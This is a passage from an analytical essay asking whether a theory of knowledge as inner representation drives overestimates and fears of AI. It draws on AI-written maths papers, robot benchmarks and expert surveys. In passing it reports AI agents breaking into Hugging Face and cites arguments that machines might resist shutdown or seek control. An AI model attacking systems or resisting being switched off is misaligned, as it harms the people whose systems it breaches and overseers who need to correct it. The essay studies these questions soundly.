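Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8. This is much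 weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. If correct, it would still be remarkable, because nobody had previously excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width next to the line where the real part is 1.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated the argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he worries about the rest and thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

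A proof that passes in Lean contains no false step, but it may prove the wrong statement. If the formal version of a theorem includes an assumption that nothing satisfies, Lean will still accept the proof, but mathematicians will learn nothing from it. People therefore still have to compare the formal statement with the claim in the manuscript. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* makes a similar point about assumptions and significance.

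Checking OpenAI's results will take time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the results.

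There is also reason for caution, because in October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions that the person who keeps the list of these problems had missed. The 2026 manuscripts are much harder to dismiss because so many of them include a proof that anyone can check by computer.

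Simon's forecast has probably come true, since only one of these results has to be both correct and important. The word "discover" may fit too, because several mathematicians suspect that the model itself posed some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this.

Felin and Holweg's claim has not been refuted so far, because proving a theorem is different from inventing a theory. A mathematician can settle an old question with methods that everyone accepts, whereas quantum mechanics required new ideas about what a measurement is. Researchers could test the claim by training a model only on text from before 1925 and asking it to explain the light that atoms emit. If it produced something like quantum mechanics, the claim would be false. A failure would be harder to interpret, since there may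 be too little text from that period to train a capable model.

### Robots in homes and offices

Simon's 1965 forecast covered all work, so cleaning a kitchen counts as much as proving a theorem in judging it. Researchers' tests are more informative than the impressive videos that robot makers publish, because a video does not show how many attempts failed.

In *Robot Utility Models* (2024), Haritheja Etukuru and colleagues trained controllers for five short jobs, such as opening a drawer or picking up a paper bag, and tested them in rooms outside the training data. The robots succeeded about 74% of the time on the first attempt, and 90% when a language model checked the result and had them try again.

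Whole chores are much harder. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which researchers at Stanford organised, teams had to get a simulated robot through 50 household activities. The winners scored about 26%, with partial credit for unfinished chores. Part of the reason is that errors accumulate. If a chore has ten steps and the robot succeeds at each with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it completes the chore with probability

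0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

At 0.99 per step, the figure rises to about 0.90. A robot that opens nine drawers out of ten is therefore still far from being able to tidy a bedroom.

In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had language models control a robot vacuum cleaner in an office. The robot had to find a delivery, work out which bag probably contained butter, take it to someone and wait for that person to pick it up. The best model completed 40% of the tasks. People controlling the same robot averaged 95%, so the gap was not due to the robot's hardware. The models did worst at planning routes and taking account of the people around them.

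All three tests used systems older than the best ones of late 2026, which may well do better. But people still do almost all the world's plumbing, nursing and house-cleaning, so Simon's forecast has not come true four decades after its deadline.

The contrast between theorems and butter is compatible with representationalism, though embodied critics may feel vindicated by it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who expected machines to surpass people, observed in 1988 that it is easier to give computers adult reasoning than a one-year-old's perception and movement. Mitchell cites the passage in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. Moravec attributed the difference to evolution, which had been perfecting perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years but had added abstract reasoning only recently. A representationalist can accept this explanation, since a skill can be very hard to build and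 still consist of representations.

### What a hit or a miss shows

A year after the *Nature* letter, the same journal published Chen, Belkin and colleagues' *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), which answered that the evidence was clear. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their claim that the machines Turing envisioned "have finally arrived".

The two articles disagree mainly about what would count as intelligence, and less about what the machines can do. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim of success to functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a system does, not on what it is made of. Feser (2026) objects that anyone who defines intelligence by behaviour begs the question. He points out that people use gold to make jewellery, but that this use is not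 what makes it gold. The same objection applies to defining intelligence as requiring a living body. If that is the definition, no performance by a machine could refute the letter, so its "never" is not a forecast.

In Aeon's *Can computers think?*, Noë goes further and says that computers don't actually do anything. He could hold this view even if a computer proved the Riemann hypothesis, by saying that its users had proved it with a tool.

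Such compatibility has a price, which a little probability makes clear. Let L be the view that knowing requires a living body, M the view that it doesn't, and E some achievement, such as an AI system's proof of an important new theorem by 2026. After E happens, the odds between the views should be

odds of M to L after E = odds before E × P(E given M) / P(E given L).

If a critic who held L gave E a probability of only 5%, and a defender of M gave it 50%, achieving E would multiply the odds in favour of M by ten. But if the critic said that L permits any behaviour, and so also gave E 50%, the odds would not change. This would protect her view from the evidence, but she couldn't cite machines' failures to support it either.

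A forecast can also be so safe that it hardly tests anything. Masi predicted in April 2026 that agents would alternate between impressive breakthroughs and significant failures, as earlier AI had. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July fit this prediction, since they organised an elaborate attack that could not have improved their scores, but almost any agent that was neither useless nor perfect would fit it too.

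Missed dates are also weak evidence, but for a different reason. *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a review of a sceptical book in The New Atlantis, notes that prophecies of human-level AI had not come true "within a generation, nor within three". *On the difficulties of acquiring mathematical experience* (2013) judged AI a "total failure in its core promises". Simon and Minsky did misjudge how long their programme would take, and Cyc's shortfall also counts against that programme. But most of the later successes came from networks that learn, so the misses reveal little about what such networks can do. For the same reason, those successes don't vindicate the symbolic version of the representationalist theory on which Simon based his hopes.

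Turing forecast that machines would take control, while Landgrebe and Smith claim that such a takeover is impossible. One clear case could prove Turing right, but no number of years without a takeover could prove him wrong or confirm Landgrebe and Smith's claim. A critic who thinks that a living body matters for what machines can do could offer a better test by naming a job and a date. She might predict that no robot will be able to look after a toddler for an afternoon by 2035. If a robot did this safely and repeatedly in ordinary homes by then, she would have to give up that forecast, though she could still deny that the robot knew what a child was.

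## Whether the theory causes overestimates and fears of AI

In three essays, critics blame both overconfident AI forecasts and fears of an AI takeover on a mistaken theory of what it is to know or think, but the mistake they identify is different in each essay.

First Things' *AI Doesn't Know What It's Doing* traces AI research's "paradigm of knowing" to David Hume, who held that the senses deliver impressions and that people reason with ideas resembling those impressions. According to the essay, a robot works the same way when its sensors report to a central processor, where software structures serve as the ideas. The essay argues that people know through senses, movement and brain working as one system in direct contact with reality, so no machine built on Hume's model will ever match them. It dismisses talk of an AI takeover as hype, but warns that people will trust AI with power grids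 and military decisions it can't handle.

*AI researchers' wrong theory of cognition is making us worry*, which began as a thread on Mastodon, objects to the phrase "cognitive task". Arithmetic is a cognitive task for people, but hardly anyone thinks a calculator uses cognition to do it. According to the essay, people forget this when a language model writes what a thinking person might write. They infer the model's inner workings from its output, and so credit it with goals. They then fear a hostile superintelligence and neglect a more mundane danger, the failures that will spread when AI replaces parts of complicated social and economic systems.

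*Artificial Intelligence? I think not!*, a post on Oxford University Press's blog, says that a misunderstanding of human intelligence "undergirds" worries about superintelligent machines. It argues that premodern philosophers took intelligence to include a wisdom that embodied beings gain from experience, but Turing and later AI researchers reduced it to solving problems. According to the post, only this redefinition lets anyone imagine a computer that understands. The post expresses a different fear, that people will become like machines.

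Of the three, only First Things clearly blames a theory of inner representations. The Oxford post blames functionalism, but someone can define intelligence as solving problems without believing in representations. The Mastodon essay describes an error that contradicts the representationalist theory. Under premise U1, understanding depends on what is inside a system, so good outputs alone cannot establish it.

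### Three meanings of "cause"

The claim that the representationalist theory causes overestimates and fears of AI could mean that the theory inspired the people who built AI, that it logically supports those estimates and fears, or that holding it leads people to them.

The charge is partly right as history. Newell, Simon and Smith described intelligent programs as systems of stored symbols, so the theory did shape early AI. The link to Hume is weaker, because he held that ideas resemble what they stand for, while Newell and Simon's symbols need not resemble anything. First Things mentions that engineers routinely separate a system's functions, which would explain the robot's layout without any influence from Hume. It also wrongly says that language models scan texts for key words and assemble the results by frequency. The influence also ran the other way, since the digital computer helped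 to revive the theory after behaviourism. In any case, the origin of a field's ideas doesn't explain why people now fear its products.

Logically, the theory provides the first premise of the understanding argument, although the conclusion also needs U2. The fear of a takeover depends much less on the theory. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual reasoning. It resembles Russell's coffee example, in which a machine with a badly specified goal resists being switched off, but adds that an AI able to improve itself may quickly become too intelligent for people to regain control. None of this depends on what knowledge is or whether anyone can copy it. The added claim does assume that a machine can keep increasing its own intelligence, and Chollet's objection about bodies and culture applies to that assumption. But someone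 could make the assumption without accepting the theory, by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour.

### People who hold one belief without the other

If the representationalist theory reliably raised estimates of AI, people who accept it should think that language models understand, and people who reject it should not. But prominent writers hold all four combinations of these views. For example, Hinton explains knowledge by features inside a network and thinks the models understand, while Thompson rejects both views.

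LeCun accepts the theory but does not share the high estimates of AI. He has long argued that intelligent machines need internal world models to predict the results of their actions. In a 2022 article that Mitchell and Krakauer quote, he and Jacob Browning wrote that systems trained on language alone are "doomed to a shallow understanding". Mitchell and Krakauer similarly take human understanding to rest on internal mental models, and they thought the language models of the time lacked the abilities that mental models give people. Fodor, the theory's best-known defender, doubted that computation could explain how people form beliefs.

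The opposite combination appears in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024). Inferentialism, which the philosopher Robert Brandom developed, explains a sentence's meaning by the inferences that speakers hold one another to, not by what the sentence stands for. For example, someone who calls a scarf scarlet must accept that it is red. Arai and Tsugawa argue that this account suits language models, which learn the relations between sentences from text and norms from people's ratings. They conclude that the models generate meaning without representing an external world.

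One step in their argument is weak. They reject the rival view that a sentence's meaning is the conditions under which it is true, because it implies that language models produce language without meaning, which they find counterintuitive. Anyone who thinks the models' words are meaningless will accept that implication. Their argument also leaves open whether the models have minds. Still, they show that a person can reject representations and think well of language models.

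The evidence about fear is less complete. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists experts' guesses at the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The list comes from a website run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. LeCun's figure is 0% and Hinton's is about 50%. First Things gives Hinton's as 10% to 20%, which is still far from LeCun's.

| | Fears an AI takeover | Dismisses the fear |
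|---|---|---|
| Explains knowing by inner representations | Hinton | LeCun |
| Rejects that explanation | No clear case; Denning comes closest | Brooks, Jaeger |

LeCun's reasons have little to do with what knowledge is. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analyse what he said on the Lex Fridman podcast. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually. He also thinks that people's own AI assistants will block hostile systems' attempts to persuade them, as spam filters block emails, and that breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

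Brooks, who built robots without central maps, also says the fear stems from "a fundamental error" (quoted in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023, *AI Risk Skepticism*). He thinks people confuse real progress in one part of AI with the much harder task of building a sentient intelligence with a will of its own. People could misjudge the field's progress in this way whatever theory of knowledge they held.

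Denning fears networks of AI agents more than a takeover. The missing combination is at least consistent, because Carlsmith's argument for the danger does not need the theory. It may simply be rare. Suppose that 90 out of 100 AI researchers accept the theory, and that 30% of researchers fear a takeover whatever they think about knowledge. Then:

- 27 accept the theory and fear a takeover,
- 63 accept it and do not,
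- 3 reject it and fear a takeover, and
- 7 reject it and do not.

Only three people would have the missing combination, even though the theory has no effect on anyone's fear.

LeCun's case shows that someone can accept the theory without having the fear, but the theory could still make the fear more likely. To find out, researchers would have to compare how common the fear is among people who accept the theory and among people who reject it.

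### What researchers have measured

The available studies do not make that comparison, because none of them measures what people think knowledge is. They do measure some related beliefs.

The 51 to 49 split over whether a model trained only on text could understand language comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of people who study natural language processing (NLP), or how computers handle language. Mitchell and Krakauer give the number of respondents as 480, which counts everyone who completed the survey, but the published percentages cover only the 327 who had recently written at least two papers for the field's main venues. Those 327 were about 5% of the researchers who met that criterion. Americans were overrepresented, and 61% of respondents in the United States agreed that such a model could understand language, compared with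 31% in Europe. Overall agreement rose to 67% when the question allowed the model to learn from images or other data as well.

Michael and colleagues also calculated how answers to different questions went together, on a scale from −1 to 1. These are the correlations with agreeing that a text-only model could understand language:

| Other statement | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Recent progress is a significant step towards AGI | +0.42 |
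| Larger versions of existing methods could solve any important NLP problem | +0.30 |
| Some important problems will need explicit representations of linguistic structure | −0.38 |

The last statement is the one in the survey most closely related to representations. Researchers who thought explicit representations were necessary were less likely to think that a text-only model could understand, so this belief was associated with lower estimates of AI. But the statement was about how to build useful systems, and a respondent could have thought that networks contain representations of another kind.

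About 36% of respondents thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This question does not appear among the 20 strongest correlations between questions from different parts of the survey, the weakest of which was 0.28, so any link between crediting models with understanding and thinking a catastrophe plausible was no stronger than that. Pessimism about the field seems to have mattered more. Among those who doubted that NLP research would do good in future, 60% thought a catastrophe plausible, compared with 32% of those who expected it to do good. Respondents could also have agreed without believing that AI would seek power, for example if they worried only about unreliable AI in military decisions, as First Things does.

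Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked more directly about control. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies, mostly from academic researchers. The answers formed two clusters. Respondents in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others exaggerate the risks. Respondents in the second expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Overall, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, and 51% expected the drives to appear. The respondents disagreed about premise D4, not D1.

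Exposure to the arguments also seems to affect people's views. Only 21% of respondents said they knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Among those more familiar with it, 29% thought future AIs would be mere tools, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some people are sceptical because they have not come across the arguments, but people who already worry also have more reason to read them.

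One of his results gives the critics some support. The safety researchers worried most, and they were also more confident than academics that existing methods could produce AGI, with an average agreement of 3.57 out of 5 compared with 2.40. However, there were only about ten of them, most from an AI safety fellowship programme, and the survey does not show that a theory of knowledge led to either their worry or their confidence.

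Koçak and colleagues looked at the reasons people give. They used language models to extract arguments from 493 episodes of the podcast and found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. They then compared opposing arguments to find the disagreements from which the others followed:

| Subject of the underlying disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
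| What causes what | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% |
| What is desirable | 11.1% |

That leaves about 4% for definitions, where we would expect disputes about what knowledge or intelligence is. The small share counts against the idea that such disputes drive the public argument, but not decisively. Speakers often leave their definitions unstated, so the language models had to infer many of them. A theory of knowledge could also influence a causal claim, such as the claim that training on more text produces more understanding. Koçak and colleagues also studied what people said and did not claim to know why they believed it.

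An experiment could test the psychological claim directly. Field asked respondents for their opinions before and after they read one of four randomly assigned passages. One was by Stuart Russell on the difficulty of controlling AI, and another was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed. A researcher could use the same design with one passage that explains knowing as storing representations and another that explains it as the activity of a living being, and ask about a takeover. She would need a larger sample than Field's. Only 87 of his respondents continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so he could easily have missed a small effect.

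### Other explanations

People were attributing understanding to chatbots as early as the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum wrote Eliza, a simple program that often turned a user's own statements into questions. Some users believed that it understood them, a tendency that sceptics still call the Eliza effect, according to Mitchell and Krakauer. Eliza stored almost no information about the world, so its users can't have been impressed by how much it stored. A critic might answer that they assumed anything that talks sensibly must contain knowledge. Perhaps they did, but if nearly everyone makes that assumption, it doesn't explain why Hinton fears a takeover and LeCun does not.

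A flawed test can also lead people to overestimate an AI, whatever they think knowledge is. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a system reads an argument and picks which of two statements is consistent with it. BERT, an early language model from Google, did nearly as well as people. Researchers then discovered that words such as "not" often indicated the correct answer. When they altered the test to remove these clues, BERT did little better than chance.

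Better evidence also raises estimates. Field reports that the release of ChatGPT significantly changed how respondents to a much larger survey saw progress towards human-level AI. Researchers are unlikely to have changed their theories of knowledge in so short a time, so what they saw ChatGPT do better explains the change, and it may have corrected an earlier underestimate. The break-in at Hugging Face likewise gave people a reason to worry about controlling AI agents, whether or not the agents know anything.

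Critics of the industry most often attribute overestimates and fears of AI to commercial interest. Companies gain when customers and investors think their products are powerful, and some critics add that warnings about extinction are a form of advertising. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the warnings caused the growth. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the resulting rush to develop AI alarmed people. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about such risks, so he is not neutral, but their explanation is plausible.

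Commercial interest is also a poor predictor of who fears AI. Hinton left Google so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, while Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, was sceptical of speculative predictions about AI's future abilities. The desire for sales and investment probably explains many exaggerated claims about products, but it explains few of the fears of people with nothing to sell.

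### How the same picture produces underestimates

If knowledge is stored content, a language model can seem to hold only what other people put there. Mitchell and Krakauer report one scholar's view that such models are compressed repositories of human knowledge, more like libraries or encyclopaedias than intelligent agents. The comparison is fair about where most of the knowledge came from, but misleading if taken to mean that the model can only repeat what somebody has already written.

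People can reach a similar underestimate without picturing knowledge as a store. Arai and Tsugawa warn against "underclaiming", which they think people do when they say that a language model merely transforms lists of numbers. It does transform lists of numbers, but that description leaves out what the transformations achieve, just as saying that a chess program switches transistors on and off leaves out that it can win games.

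The extreme version of the storage picture treats a language model as a lookup table with a ready answer for every question. A little arithmetic rules this out. If a question has 20 words and each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, the number of possible sequences is

10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰,

which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these sequences are nonsense, but even a tiny fraction of them would far exceed the few gigabytes that a model with 8 billion weights can hold. A model that gives sensible answers to unfamiliar questions has to work them out from something more compact. Someone who thinks of it as a table will expect it to fail whenever a problem is new. If she is responsible for a company's security, she may wrongly assume that an AI agent cannot exploit a flaw in her software that nobody has yet described.
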